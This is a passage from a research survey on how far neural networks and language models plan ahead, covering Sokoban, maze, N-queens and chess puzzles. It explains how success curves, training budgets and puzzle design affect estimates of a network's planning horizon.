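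The researchers made this change to the real network by multiplying the weights that update its memory by 1.2. Without further training, the network solved zig-zag levels up to 25×25, but on larger boards the plan faded again. Stronger scaling was unreliable. At a factor of 1.4, the plan for one 40×40 level got stuck in a loop while the rest of the memory became chaotic.

The cutoff at 16 therefore limits how far this trained network can extend a plan, but not what the architecture can do. The replacement readout is also unlikely to have caused the failure, because the researchers used the same kind of readout before and after the repair.

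### Corridors that test counting

Models can solve fewer Sokoban puzzles as the solutions get longer, even when the puzzles need almost no foresight. In *SokoBench*, Monti, Nicolini and colleagues (2026) gave language models corridors one square wide and 5 to 100 squares long, with the player at one end, a target at the other and a box between them. The player only has to keep walking in the same direction. The models could write out their reasoning but had to give the exact list of moves.

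Three models from 2025 (DeepSeek R1, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss-120B) became much less accurate once the solution passed about 25 moves. Monti and colleagues call this a constraint on forward planning, but their analysis points mainly to errors in counting. The chance of a mistake grows with the length of the corridor, as it does with the length of the line when a chess answer must be correct throughout. A model with a 3 percent chance of losing count at each square would get 47 percent of 25-square corridors right and 5 percent of 100-square ones.

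A second experiment supports this explanation. GPT-5-mini only had to describe the level in a formal language, and a conventional planning program found the moves. Accuracy improved only modestly, even though only 7 of the 320 runs produced an invalid description. In many of the other failures, the plan went in the right direction but was too short, because the model had described a corridor of the wrong length. Vertical corridors were also harder than horizontal ones, although they require the same plan.

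The corridor and zig-zag tests both use long routes with easy choices, and success falls sharply in both. The cause is mostly miscounting in the corridors, while in the zig-zags the plan fades. The success curves alone would not distinguish these two causes.

### Why one network has several horizons

The measurements of DRC(3,3) give very different figures for how far ahead it plans:

| Measurement | Result |
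|---|---|
| Growth of the plan on a 20×20 level | 7–10 squares from the box and the target within the first four steps |
| Distance at which the plan fades on a 40×40 level | 10–15 squares |
| Box moves readable on hard 10×10 levels | 50 steps in advance |
| Largest zig-zag board solved | 15×15, or 25×25 with stronger connections |

Some of these figures count squares and others count time steps. A box may stay still for 50 steps while the player moves the other three, and then need only a short push to its target. The network can work out that short route at the start, alongside the others, and store it. A move can therefore be read from the network 50 steps in advance even if the network has not planned an unbroken route of 50 squares.

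Some of the network's channels hold moves up to about 10 steps away, and others hold moves 10 to 50 steps away. If two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, the later push stays in a long-term channel until the first box has passed. When Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the 59 channels for planned routes had carried over from the previous step, the solve rate dropped by 57.6 percent. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 percent.

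Board size also affects the result. On 10×10 boards, routes are short enough for the network's plan to stay intact along the whole route. A larger board can expose a weakness that did not matter in training, so a planning horizon measured on one board size does not carry over to another.

Finally, how far ahead a network appears to plan depends on when researchers measure it. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) compared similar two-layer and four-layer networks that made only one pass through their layers per move. At the start of a level, a probe recovered more of the player's future moves from the four-layer network. The two-layer network caught up over the next few moves, and the two performed almost equally well overall. A test at the first move alone could therefore make the two-layer network appear to plan less far ahead, even though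 it can finish planning as it moves the player.

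## Mazes and the effect of training on measured reach

A sharp limit on how far ahead a network looks can disappear with more training. In a maze test from November 2026, a network ignored any wall more than about two cells away. After longer training on the same maps, it solved every test maze, including those where the deciding wall was twelve cells away. Other networks, trained only on small mazes, solve mazes about 500 times larger when they run for more steps, but some fail on small mazes with a slightly different layout.

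### Dead ends and required depth

A maze can require a search depth much smaller than the length of its route, because a solver can rule out a wrong corridor as soon as the search reaches its dead end.

Dead-end filling solves any maze without loops by repeating one step. In each round, the solver fills in every open square that has only one open neighbour, except the start and the exit. Suppose a corridor leads from the start to a junction. One branch runs through A and B to the exit, and the other runs through X and Y to a dead end at Z. In the first round, the solver fills Z, whose only open neighbour is Y. Y then has only one open neighbour, so the solver fills Y in the second round. It fills X in the third, which leaves only the route through A and B.

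The number of rounds depends on the deepest dead end, not the length of the route. If the correct branch had 300 squares, the solver would still need only three rounds, and it could fill a hundred other short dead ends at the same time. Each round uses information only from neighbouring squares, but after three rounds the choice at J depends on a square three steps away. A network that repeats a local operation can therefore look further ahead by repeating it more times.

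The method gets stuck on loops, because every square on a loop keeps at least two open neighbours.

### The fork experiment

Razlighi and colleagues used their maze with two mirror-image corridors to test how training affects a network's reach. A single wall blocks one corridor 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 or 12 cells from the fork, so the correct first move is into the other. Every map has a twin with the wall on the opposite side, so a network that ignores the wall is right half the time.

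The researchers trained four copies of their video model on the same 40,000 maps, for the same number of steps and with the same random seed. Every training clip showed the correct first move. The copies differed only in what the clip showed next:

- nothing further
- the next eight moves of the route
- the next three moves of the route
- seven moves that wandered off the route

The researchers then scored only the first move, on 320 new maps for each distance.

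The model that learned only the first move was right 99.4 percent of the time when the wall was one cell away and 92.8 percent when it was two cells away. Its accuracy fell to 57.8 percent at three cells and to chance at five or more. The model that learned to draw eight moves scored 99 to 100 percent up to eight cells and 91.6 percent at twelve.

The first model's accuracy falls abruptly after two cells, but this limit was a result of its training budget. When the researchers doubled the training steps, the same kind of model scored 84.7 percent on walls three to eight cells away, and with eight times the steps, it solved every test fork. The architecture could therefore reach much further than the first model's results suggested, even though the distances are exact and the paired maps remove giveaways.

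### Controls for labels and clip length

Longer clips could help for reasons unrelated to the route, such as giving the model more frames to draw. The wandering clips, which test this, improved accuracy when the wall was three cells away but not when it was five or more cells away. Clips with three moves of the true route also helped only when the wall was up to three cells away. The model had to learn from moves that led toward a distant wall before it could use that wall.

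A clip of eight moves also contains eight correct decisions, while a first-move clip contains one. Razlighi and colleagues therefore trained another copy on every decision along the same routes, presenting each as a separate first-move example. After the original number of training steps, this copy could not use distant walls. It scored only 43.1 percent even at two cells, probably because one in eight of its examples showed the fork.

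After eight times as many training steps, it had trained on each fork as often as the original first-move model had. It then did much better than that model, so the extra decisions were useful. But it still did worse on distant walls than the model that drew eight moves, which had trained for an eighth as many steps.

| What the model learned to predict | Training steps | Wall 3–8 cells away | Wall 12 cells away |
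|---|---|---|---|
| First move | 2,500 | 54.2% | Chance |
| First move | 5,000 | 84.7% | 70.9% |
| First move | 20,000 | 100% | 100% |
| Each route decision, separately | 2,500 | 53.4% | – |
| Each route decision, separately | 20,000 | 94.2% | 70.0% |
| Next eight moves, together | 2,500 | 99.7% | 91.6% |

Razlighi and colleagues argue that drawing the route helps because it gives the model a series of easier problems to learn from. The first move may depend on a wall eight cells away, but each later move in the clip is closer to that wall. The model can learn the nearby cases first and link them together. Frydenlund gives a similar explanation for path-star graphs, that easier versions of a problem help a network learn the full one. The video model also generates all its frames together, so unlike a language model under teacher forcing, it doesn't receive a clean copy of the earlier moves.

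The benefit weakened when the wall was well beyond the eight moves in the clip. The model scored 96 percent with the wall at ten cells, 87 percent at fourteen and 71 percent at sixteen.

A perfect score at twelve cells doesn't prove that a model looks twelve steps ahead. The model receives the whole maze as a picture, so it could find the wall and choose the opposite corridor without following either corridor cell by cell. The experiment measures how far away a decisive clue can be and still affect the first move. This makes the early failures more striking, because short training didn't teach the model even the simple rule it needed.

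### Other puzzles that respond to training

The same researchers ran a similar test in which dead ends lie a known number of moves ahead. In the N-queens puzzle, the player places queens on a board so that no two share a row, column or diagonal. On each test board, the next row has two possible squares. One allows a complete solution, and the other leads to a dead end after zero, one or two further placements. Every board is paired with its mirror image, so guessing is right half the time.

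| Further placements before the dead end | Learned the next queen only | Learned to draw all missing queens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.7% | 90.4% |
| 1 | 62.3% | 80.2% |
| 2 | 48.5% | 58.7% |

With 1,200 boards at each depth, the difference in the last row is unlikely to be due to chance. The first model appears to look at most one further placement ahead, while the second still does better than guessing on boards that require two.

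Training also mattered on the terrain maps, where the best first step depends on penalties further along the route. An image model that learned to draw whole routes chose a correct first step on 97.3 percent of test maps. A model that learned one move at a time reached 83.1 percent with the same number of training steps, but training it for three times as many steps closed most of the gap, raising its score to 94.5 percent.

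Training also has a large effect on language-style transformers. *Transformers Can Navigate Mazes With Multi-Step Prediction* (2024) reports that a network with 15 million parameters solved 13.3 percent of 30×30 mazes after next-token training, while one with 8 million parameters solved 85.5 percent after training to predict several steps at once. Comparing these networks by size alone would be misleading about how well transformers can plan a route.

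### From small mazes to large ones

In the fork experiment, extra training extended the network's reach. Recurrent networks can also extend their reach after training, because they apply the same layers repeatedly and can run for more iterations on a larger maze. Thinking steps in Sokoban work similarly.

Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, trained recurrent networks on 9×9 mazes and tested them on 13×13 ones. (These sizes count walls as well as open squares, so a 9×9 maze has only a 5×5 grid of cells.) The networks solved some of the larger mazes, but their answers often deteriorated when they ran for too long. Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, call this problem overthinking and made two changes to prevent it:

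1. The network receives the original maze again at every iteration, so errors in its memory cannot erase the problem.
2. During training, the network often starts from a partial solution that it reached after a random number of iterations. It therefore has to learn steps that work at any point, and cannot rely on counting iterations.

With both changes, a network trained on 9×9 mazes for at most 30 iterations solved 97 percent of 59×59 mazes. Without the second change it solved 83 percent, and without the first it failed completely. When the researchers erased the network's internal state after 50 iterations, it solved the maze again from the original picture. This stability may explain why extra iterations help so much on mazes, while the Sokoban network's plan fades on large boards.

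The network also solved 74 of 100 mazes of size 201×201 in 2,000 iterations. In 20 of the 26 failures, only one pixel of the answer was wrong. Bansal and colleagues also show an 801×801 maze that the network solved in 20,000 iterations.

Etcheverry, Miotti and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning with Neural Cellular Automata*, get better results from a much smaller network, with about 10,000 parameters compared with 784,000 in Bansal and colleagues' network. It trained on 9×9 mazes for about three minutes. Each square updates its state using only the 3×3 patch around it. Activity spreads along many corridors at once, then waves travel back from the dead ends and erase those corridors until only the route is left.

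| Maze size | Bansal and colleagues: iterations | Solved | Etcheverry and colleagues: iterations | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13×13 | 100 | 99.9% | 300 | 100% |
| 59×59 | 1,000 | 97.3% | 2,000 | 100% |
| 201×201 | 2,000 | 74.0% | 13,000 | 100% |

The difference in iterations is smaller than it looks. Each iteration of the older network runs about five layers, so 2,000 iterations amount to roughly 10,000 layers.

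### Iterations and reach

In a network with only local connections, the number of iterations sets an upper limit on reach. Information moves at most one square per iteration in the network of Etcheverry and colleagues, so a dead end 500 squares away cannot affect a choice before iteration 500. In the network of Bansal and colleagues, information can move about five squares per iteration, one per layer. A transformer has no such limit, because one layer can connect distant positions.

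But a network can need far fewer iterations than the route has steps. Etcheverry and colleagues trained another local network on 30×30 mazes whose solutions have at least 110 steps. They compared it with the Tiny Recursive Model, in which every square can exchange information with every other at each step. Each network solved about 79 percent of 1,000 test mazes. On the 679 mazes that both solved, the local network settled on the correct route after 42 iterations on average. The Tiny Recursive Model needed about three prediction steps, or roughly twelve updates of its internal state.

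Neither figure is close to 110, because both networks work on many parts of the maze in parallel. The time a network takes to find a route is therefore a poor measure of the route's length.

Some networks cover long routes in stages. *Continuous Thought Machines* (2025) describes one that learned to output routes of up to 100 steps on 39×39 mazes. It reports nearly perfect results on longer routes in mazes of that size when the researchers applied the network repeatedly. Accuracy declined on 99×99 mazes. Success on a 300-step route would show that the repeated procedure works over that distance, but each run would have to cover only part of it.

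### Small mazes that the same networks fail

Larger mazes test only one kind of generalization. In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (2024), Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues tested Bansal and colleagues' network on variations other than size. With 3,000 iterations, the network solved all 100 test mazes at every size up to 99×99, as long as the layouts resembled its training mazes.

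Those training mazes had no loops, and the start was always at a dead end, so there was only one possible first move. Under a strict definition, that move requires a search depth of zero, however large the maze is. The network still has to choose correctly later in the route, but the size of the maze doesn't show how much lookahead any of those choices requires.

When the start could have several exits, the network's accuracy on 9×9 mazes, the size it had trained on, dropped from 100 to 72 percent, even though it solves 99×99 mazes. A related network in *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation* (Anil, Pokle and colleagues, 2022) scored 94 percent on this test but was less accurate on mazes larger than 59×59.

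Loops reduced accuracy even more. It fell rapidly as Knutson and colleagues added them, and running the network of Bansal and colleagues for more than 30 iterations didn't help. Its wrong answers often included whole loops, which is also how dead-end filling fails. The network's output matched that of dead-end filling on 98.8 percent of 143,000 mazes, including cases where both were wrong. An earlier Alignment Forum post, *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, reached a similar conclusion by plotting a recurrent network's output after each step.

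The match is not perfect, because dead-end filling can solve mazes in which the start has several exits. The network seems to have learned an approximation that works under its training conditions. Its success on large mazes is strong evidence that it can repeat this method thousands of times without losing the solution, but much weaker evidence that it can plan a route through any maze.

Adding even a few loops to the training mazes made new versions of the network much more accurate overall, but worse at extending their method to larger mazes. Knutson and colleagues could not identify a clear algorithm in these versions. A researcher who measured reach only by maze size would conclude that the more varied training had made the network worse, although the new versions could solve many mazes that the original could not.

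The researchers also checked whether a network has to settle into a fixed internal state to solve large mazes. Anil and colleagues had found that networks did better on harder problems if they reached the same long-run behaviour from any starting state, but this behaviour need not be a fixed state. Bansal and colleagues' network usually ended up alternating between two states and still gave the correct route. A rule that stops a network once its internal state stops changing could therefore leave it running long after it has solved the maze.

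### Near misses and limited budgets

In mazes with loops, a test that accepts only shortest routes treats a longer route to the exit the same as one that never reaches it. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) examines 36 failures from six runs of 1,000 mazes each, using the same kind of 30×30 mazes as Etcheverry and colleagues. Three were timeouts. In 31 of the other 33, the network drew a complete route that was longer than necessary, usually by two steps.

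Language models that write out their reasoning can also fail because they run out of room to write. In *From Pixels to BFS* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 96 percent of the mazes in the main set but only four of ten 20×20 mazes. In three of those four, it correctly recognized that there was no route to the exit. It found a route in only one of the other seven, whose routes were 28 to 42 steps long.

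Only two of the six failures reached the limit of 8,192 tokens, although the paper argues that the model checks squares one by one in its written reasoning until it runs out of tokens. In three others, the model gave the correct route length but the wrong route, and in the last it wrongly concluded that there was no route. Repeating the test with a higher limit would show how many of these failures come from the limit and how many from mistakes in following the maze.

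## What a success curve says about a planning horizon

Researchers cannot infer a planning horizon from a success curve unless they also know how the network solves the puzzles. BT4's scores on mates in one to five fit a horizon of one, three or five moves equally well, depending on how many puzzles the network solves by recognition. With further controls, researchers can use a success to set a lower limit on the horizon, but using a failure to set an upper limit is much harder.

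### Three models of a falling curve

Let p(n) be the success rate at required depth n, and g the success rate of guessing. If a network looks exactly H steps ahead, its curve has a cutoff:

p(n) = s for n ≤ H, and p(n) = g for n > H

where s is close to 1.

Alternatively, the network may have no fixed limit but be equally likely to make a mistake at every step. If q is the chance of getting one step right, then

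p(n) = qⁿ

In a mixture, the network recognizes the answer to a share r(n) of the puzzles at depth n and uses lookahead on the rest:

p(n) = r(n) + (1 − r(n)) × ℓ(n)

Here ℓ(n) is the success rate of lookahead, which is a constant a up to the horizon H and g beyond it.

### Fitting the models to BT4's mate scores

The table compares the first two models with BT4's accuracy. The guessing rate is 5 percent, roughly how often a random legal move solves a Lichess puzzle. The constant-error model uses q = 0.933, which makes it match BT4's score on mates in five exactly.

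| Puzzle | BT4 | Cutoff at three moves | Constant error, q = 0.933 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mate in 1 | 99.6% | Near 100% | 93.3% |
| Mate in 2 | 97.0% | Near 100% | 87.0% |
| Mate in 3 | 89.0% | Near 100% | 81.2% |
| Mate in 4 | 77.6% | 5% | 75.8% |
| Mate in 5 | 70.7% | 5% | 70.7% |

The cutoff model fits the results poorly, because BT4 still solves more than three quarters of mates in four. A cutoff at five moves or more would be consistent with that result but would not explain why the success rate declines from mates in one to mates in five.

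The constant-error model predicts 87 percent on mates in two, ten points below the real score. Sampling error is only about a tenth of a point, since there are 20,000 puzzles of that length. The value of q that best fits all five scores is about 0.946, but its predictions are still more than seven points too low on mates in two and five points too high on mates in five. Counting plies instead of moves helps little, since a constant error per ply that matches the score on mates in five predicts 89 percent on mates in two. BT4's success rate therefore falls faster with mate length than a constant error rate predicts.

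The mixture fits perfectly, but it does so for almost any horizon. The table shows the share of puzzles that BT4 would have to recognize for three horizons, assuming that lookahead finds the answer half the time when a puzzle is within reach (a = 0.5).

| Puzzle | Horizon of 1 move | Horizon of 3 moves | Horizon of 5 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mate in 1 | 99.2% | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| Mate in 2 | 96.8% | 94.0% | 94.0% |
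| Mate in 3 | 88.4% | 78.0% | 78.0% |
| Mate in 4 | 76.4% | 76.4% | 55.2% |
| Mate in 5 | 69.2% | 69.2% | 41.4% |

Each column reproduces all five of BT4's scores exactly. Each is also plausible, since we expect recognition to become less common as mates get longer. The model lets the share vary freely at each depth, so it can fit any curve that stays between the success rate of lookahead and 100 percent.

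If the recognized share were the same at every depth, the mixture would produce a curve that is flat up to the horizon, drops once and is flat again. BT4's curve falls at every step, which rules out this simple version. To test the version in which the recognized share varies with depth, researchers need to measure that share separately.

Fourth, the horizon may vary from one position to another. The success rate at depth n would then be the share of positions in which the network looks at least n moves ahead. BT4 would look at least five moves ahead in 70.7 percent of positions, exactly four in 6.9 percent, exactly three in 11.4 percent, and so on. These numbers also fit the success curve perfectly, but no single number would describe the horizon.

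### How the threshold changes the answer

The horizon researchers report depends on how much success they require, even when they agree on the curve. The table applies three success thresholds to BT4 and to GPT-5.4, using the path-star results of Xu and colleagues. The percentages are accuracy for BT4 and average skill for GPT-5.4.

| Threshold | GPT-5.4, no examples | GPT-5.4, three examples | BT4 on mates |
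|---|---|---|---|
| At least 95% | 3 edges | 4 edges | 2 moves |
| At least 50% | 4 edges | 6 edges or more | 5 moves or more |
| Detectably above guessing | 5 edges | 7 edges | 5 moves or more |

GPT-5.4's horizon could be from three to seven edges, depending partly on the prompt. Adding three solved examples to the prompt raised its average skill on five-edge paths from 0.46 to 0.82 without changing the network.

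A threshold of "detectably above guessing" also depends on the number of test puzzles. Suppose a network's skill on two-path graphs is 0.7ⁿ at a depth of n edges, so it shrinks by 30 percent with each extra edge. Under the strict statistical rule that Xu and colleagues use, the same network would typically show detectable skill up to two edges with 100 puzzles per depth, up to six with 2,048, and up to fifteen with a million.

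Detecting an effect half as large generally takes about four times as many puzzles. If skill declines gradually with depth, a large enough test can detect some skill at almost any depth, so the measured horizon depends on the number of puzzles. Defining the horizon as the depth where skill falls to 50 percent avoids this problem, because extra puzzles then only make the estimate more precise. The 50 percent threshold is still arbitrary, so a paper should report the whole curve with its margins of error.

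### Puzzles that differ in more than depth

A success curve can also fall when depth has no effect, if the deeper puzzles differ in some other way. Suppose a network solves 95 percent of mates with a common pattern and 50 percent of the others, at every depth. If common patterns make up 90 percent of mates in one but only 40 percent of mates in five, accuracy falls from about 91 to 68 percent. Accuracy can also fall if deeper puzzles offer more legal moves.

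The best remedy is to vary these features separately. Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues (2025) did this for people in *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*. Each of their 90 puzzles shows a grid with up to eight gems, and the player must collect them all without visiting any point twice. Some puzzles can be solved by always going to the nearest gem, while others require a plan that covers up to eight gems. The researchers included shallow, medium and deep puzzles on each of three map sizes.

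Success fell with both required depth and map size, but on the shallowest puzzles it was about the same on every map. If all the deep puzzles had been on large maps, the researchers could not have distinguished the two effects.

Familiarity is harder to match, because nobody knows exactly what will be familiar to a network. One approach is to change a puzzle's appearance without changing its depth. Razlighi and colleagues mirrored their chess boards from left to right. This produces unusual positions but preserves the solution as long as castling isn't involved. Mirroring lowered the image model's accuracy by only 1.9 points, compared with 6.9 points for the copying rule that uses 16 training positions. Swapping the colours was a weaker control, since it didn't lower the copying rule's accuracy.

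Neither check measures how familiarity changes with depth. Researchers could find out by plotting separate success curves for the original and mirrored boards. If the curves moved further apart as puzzles got deeper, recognizing familiar positions would explain part of the accuracy gap between shallow and deep puzzles.

### Testing the method on a searcher of known depth

Researchers can calibrate a method of reading success curves by giving the same puzzles to a search program of known depth and checking whether the method recovers that depth. No published study appears to have done this for a neural network's puzzle curve, but a small example shows what can go wrong.

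Imagine four chess programs that use minimax, a search that tries every move and every reply and assumes that each side chooses its best option. All four search exactly five plies, so their true horizon is a mate in three. They differ in two ways:

- Two of them never make mistakes within that range. The other two have a 10 percent chance of losing track at each move of the mate.
- When the search finds nothing, two of them play a random legal move, which is right 5 percent of the time. The other two use a good pattern rule, which is right 60 percent of the time.

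The table shows how often each program would solve mates of one to five moves.

| Program | 1 move | 2 moves | 3 moves | 4 moves | 5 moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact search, random fallback | 100% | 100% | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Exact search, pattern fallback | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| Error-prone search, random fallback | 91% | 82% | 74% | 5% | 5% |
| Error-prone search, pattern fallback | 96% | 92% | 89% | 60% | 60% |

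A 95 percent threshold gives the correct horizon for the two exact programs, but it gives a horizon of one move for the error-prone program with the pattern rule and no horizon for the error-prone program that falls back on random moves. A 50 percent threshold gives the correct horizon for both programs with a random fallback, but it gives at least five moves for the two with the pattern rule. Both thresholds fail for the error-prone program with the pattern rule, which most resembles a real network. A 70 percent threshold gives the correct horizon for all four programs, but researchers could only choose it because they already know those horizons. It would also fail if the pattern rule were right 75 percent of the time.

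In this example, the position of the largest drop is a better guide, because every program's accuracy drops most between mates in three and mates in four. BT4's drop there is 11.4 points, which agrees with Cruz's finding that the signs of lookahead in an older Leela network are faint by the seventh ply. But BT4's accuracy also drops by 8 points from mates in two to mates in three, and by 7 points from mates in four to mates in five. A change in the kind of puzzle could easily account for differences this small.

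A method that recovers only the depth of a perfect searcher may be wrong for a network, so a useful calibration would include searchers that make mistakes and recognize patterns.

### Estimates of human planning depth

Researchers have estimated planning depth more thoroughly in people. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs et al., 2023) estimates it from the moves people choose, including their mistakes, rather than from a success curve. The game is four-in-a-row, in which two players take turns placing pieces anywhere on a 4×9 board and the first to line up four wins.

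The researchers fit a search program to each person's moves. The program works as follows:

1. It scores a board by counting patterns, such as three pieces in a row with the fourth square empty. It overlooks some of these patterns at random.
2. It extends the line of play that currently looks best for both sides, discarding moves that score much worse than the best one.
3. It passes the new scores back to the earlier moves, so a different line may now look best.
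4. After each round, it stops with a fixed probability. It then plays the move with the best score.

The researchers adjust settings such as the stopping probability and the value of each pattern until the program predicts the person's moves as well as possible. It correctly predicted 40.8 percent of the moves they had kept out of the fitting. They define planning depth as the length of the best line in the fitted program's search.

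The estimates of planning depth were between four and six plies. They rose by about a quarter of a ply per session when 30 people practised for five sessions, and a sample of 1,000 users of a mobile version showed a similar increase. The estimates were also higher when players had 20 seconds per move than when they had five, as we would expect if they measure how much people calculate.

The researchers report that they can estimate these depths reliably from choices alone, and that their method distinguishes deeper planning from changes in how players value patterns. But the figure of four to six depends on an assumption about when people stop thinking. The program often keeps searching after its decision is settled. The estimates were lower when the researchers replaced random stopping with a rule that stops the search once the decision is unlikely to change. The researchers could not determine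 from choices how strict that rule should be. The increase with practice appeared across a range of settings, so it is more certain than the depth itself.

The amount of search is also a poor guide to its depth. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* models experienced players with a similar program that runs for 636 rounds, the average that van Opheusden and colleagues estimated. That many rounds reaches a depth of only about five plies.

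*Searching for answers* (Gobet and Waters, 2023) relates the four-in-a-row study to an old debate about whether expertise comes mainly from recognizing patterns or from looking ahead. The two may be hard to separate. Van Opheusden and colleagues found that experienced players were better at reconstructing the game's important patterns, and suggest that this skill lets players evaluate positions faster and so search deeper.

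Estimates for chess vary even more. Eluchans and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, report that classic studies found top players look 3.6 to 5.4 moves ahead on average and 6.8 to 9.1 at most, while another study found that grandmasters look 13.8 moves ahead on average.

Their own experiment suggests that people may not have a single planning depth. They wrote eight versions of a planner that differ only in how many gems each considers at a time. The version with depth 3 finds the shortest path that collects three gems, follows it, and plans again. A puzzle's required depth is the smallest depth at which a planner can solve it. The researchers then counted how many gems 65 people collected before first turning back, and compared these counts with the results of 500 runs of each planner.

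In every group of puzzles, the planner with the minimum required depth was most often the best match for people. People seemed to plan one gem ahead when that was enough and eight ahead when they had to. A person's results on easy puzzles would therefore be weak evidence of how far ahead that person can plan.

The evidence for this finding is weaker when the planners can make random moves, a change that improves their fit to people's choices. With random moves allowed, a planner that searched to the minimum depth for each puzzle described people no better than one that always looked eight gems ahead. The best-fitting amount of randomness also increased with required depth, so some of what looks like a shorter horizon could be a higher error rate.

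A longer horizon also doesn't guarantee success on shallower puzzles. A planner with depth 6 can fail a puzzle that a planner with depth 5 solves, because the shortest path through six gems may lead to a dead end while the shortest path through five leaves a way to reach the rest.

### Comparing networks with known searchers

The closest equivalent for networks is to play them against searchers of known depth. *Learning to Play Othello with Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes a network that chose Othello moves without search. The network played 2,000 games against the Othello program Edax at each search depth from two to five plies. It was more likely to lose once Edax searched three plies, and at five plies its odds of winning were one to nine.

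The network therefore played about as well as a two- or three-ply search. It could have done so with less lookahead than that if it judges positions better than Edax, but would have needed more if it judges them worse.

Agreement with expert moves also does not always rise with playing strength. When Edax searched five plies instead of four, it won more games against the network but did not predict the moves in the network's data set any better.

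In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026), Chen, Li and colleagues applied the human method to language models that write out their reasoning while playing four-in-a-row. They used GPT-5 to convert 9,696 pieces of written reasoning from 14 models into trees of the moves and replies each model had considered, so they didn't have to infer the search from the moves it played. The deepest line in a tree averaged 1.78 plies, and the averages for individual models ranged from 1 to 3.48.

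The researchers then tested whether the deeper parts of these trees affected the choice of move. One program used each whole tree and passed scores back from its ends, and another scored only the board after each candidate move. The simpler program predicted the moves better for every model compared. It alone was right in 1,236 cases, and the other program alone in 512.

An intervention on three of the models gave a similar result. When the researchers deleted all the reasoning about the chosen move, the models changed their moves 32 to 60 percent of the time. When the researchers restored only the paragraphs about the move and its immediate consequences, the rate fell to between 2.5 and 4.5 percent. Restoring the deeper analysis as well lowered the rate by at most another 2.1 percentage points.

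This is good evidence that the models make little use of the deeper lines they write down, but weaker evidence that they choose moves without considering the future, because the simpler program also counts unfinished rows. An opponent's open row of three means that the opponent can win on the next ply, so a program that counts such rows is responding to a future event without searching. The models may also do some lookahead inside each forward pass without writing it down.

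Chen and colleagues contrast the 1.78 plies with the four to six plies estimated for people, but they acknowledge that the methods differ. The 1.78 comes from counting moves that a model wrote down, while the estimate for people is the depth of a program fitted to their choices. To compare the two fairly, researchers would have to fit the same program to the model's moves and to people's moves.

### When success gives a lower limit

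Success at depth d shows that a network's horizon is at least d only if the puzzles cannot be solved with less lookahead. Running a search limited to depth d − 1 on the same puzzles can help check this. If the search does better than guessing, some of those puzzles can be solved with less lookahead than their label implies. The search should have a sensible rule for choosing a move when it finds no solution, since a real network would have one.

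A more direct control uses pairs of puzzles that look the same up to depth d − 1 and differ only at depth d, where the difference changes the correct first step. A network that does not use this difference gives the same answer to both puzzles, so it scores zero if a pair counts only when both answers are correct. The mirrored maze forks worked this way, although a network could still detect the distant wall without tracing the route to it.

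The puzzles must also be unfamiliar to the network. Fresh random labels ensure this for graph puzzles, but no method fully rules out familiar positions in chess. If the claim is about a single forward pass, the network must also answer in one pass.

With these controls, success shows that information d steps away influences the choice. To show that the network makes that choice by following the steps, researchers also need to examine its internals. Xu and colleagues measured the share of their small transformer's attention to edges that went to the correct path. On graphs with three or more paths, this share was well above an even split when the network had learned the task, and close to an even split when it had not. On graphs with two paths, it was about half in both cases, possibly because the network could check one path and choose the other by elimination. Attention alone doesn't prove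 that the network used the path, so an intervention would be better evidence.

### When failure gives an upper limit

A failure at depth d supports an upper limit only if the test could have detected success. If a network gets exactly 50 of 100 two-path puzzles right, its true accuracy could still be almost 60 percent, a skill of 0.2. If it gets 1,024 of 2,048 right, its true accuracy is unlikely to be above 52.2 percent, a skill of about 0.04. Researchers can then say that any ability at that depth is very small, not just that they didn't detect any.

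The network should do well on shallower puzzles that have the same size, breadth and answer format. Otherwise, its failures on deeper puzzles may come from misreading the puzzle or being unable to express the answer. If it passes this check, researchers still have to try other prompts and examples, and look for the correct answer in its intermediate layers. If they search for internal signs of lookahead, they also need a positive control showing that their method detects lookahead at a depth where the network is known to use it, with a similar number of equally difficult puzzles.

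Even then, the limit applies only to that trained network. Any limit on what the same architecture could learn is provisional, because researchers can't try every training method.

The exception is a limit that follows from the architecture, such as the one on maze networks with only local connections. The known architectural limits for large transformers are too loose to be useful.
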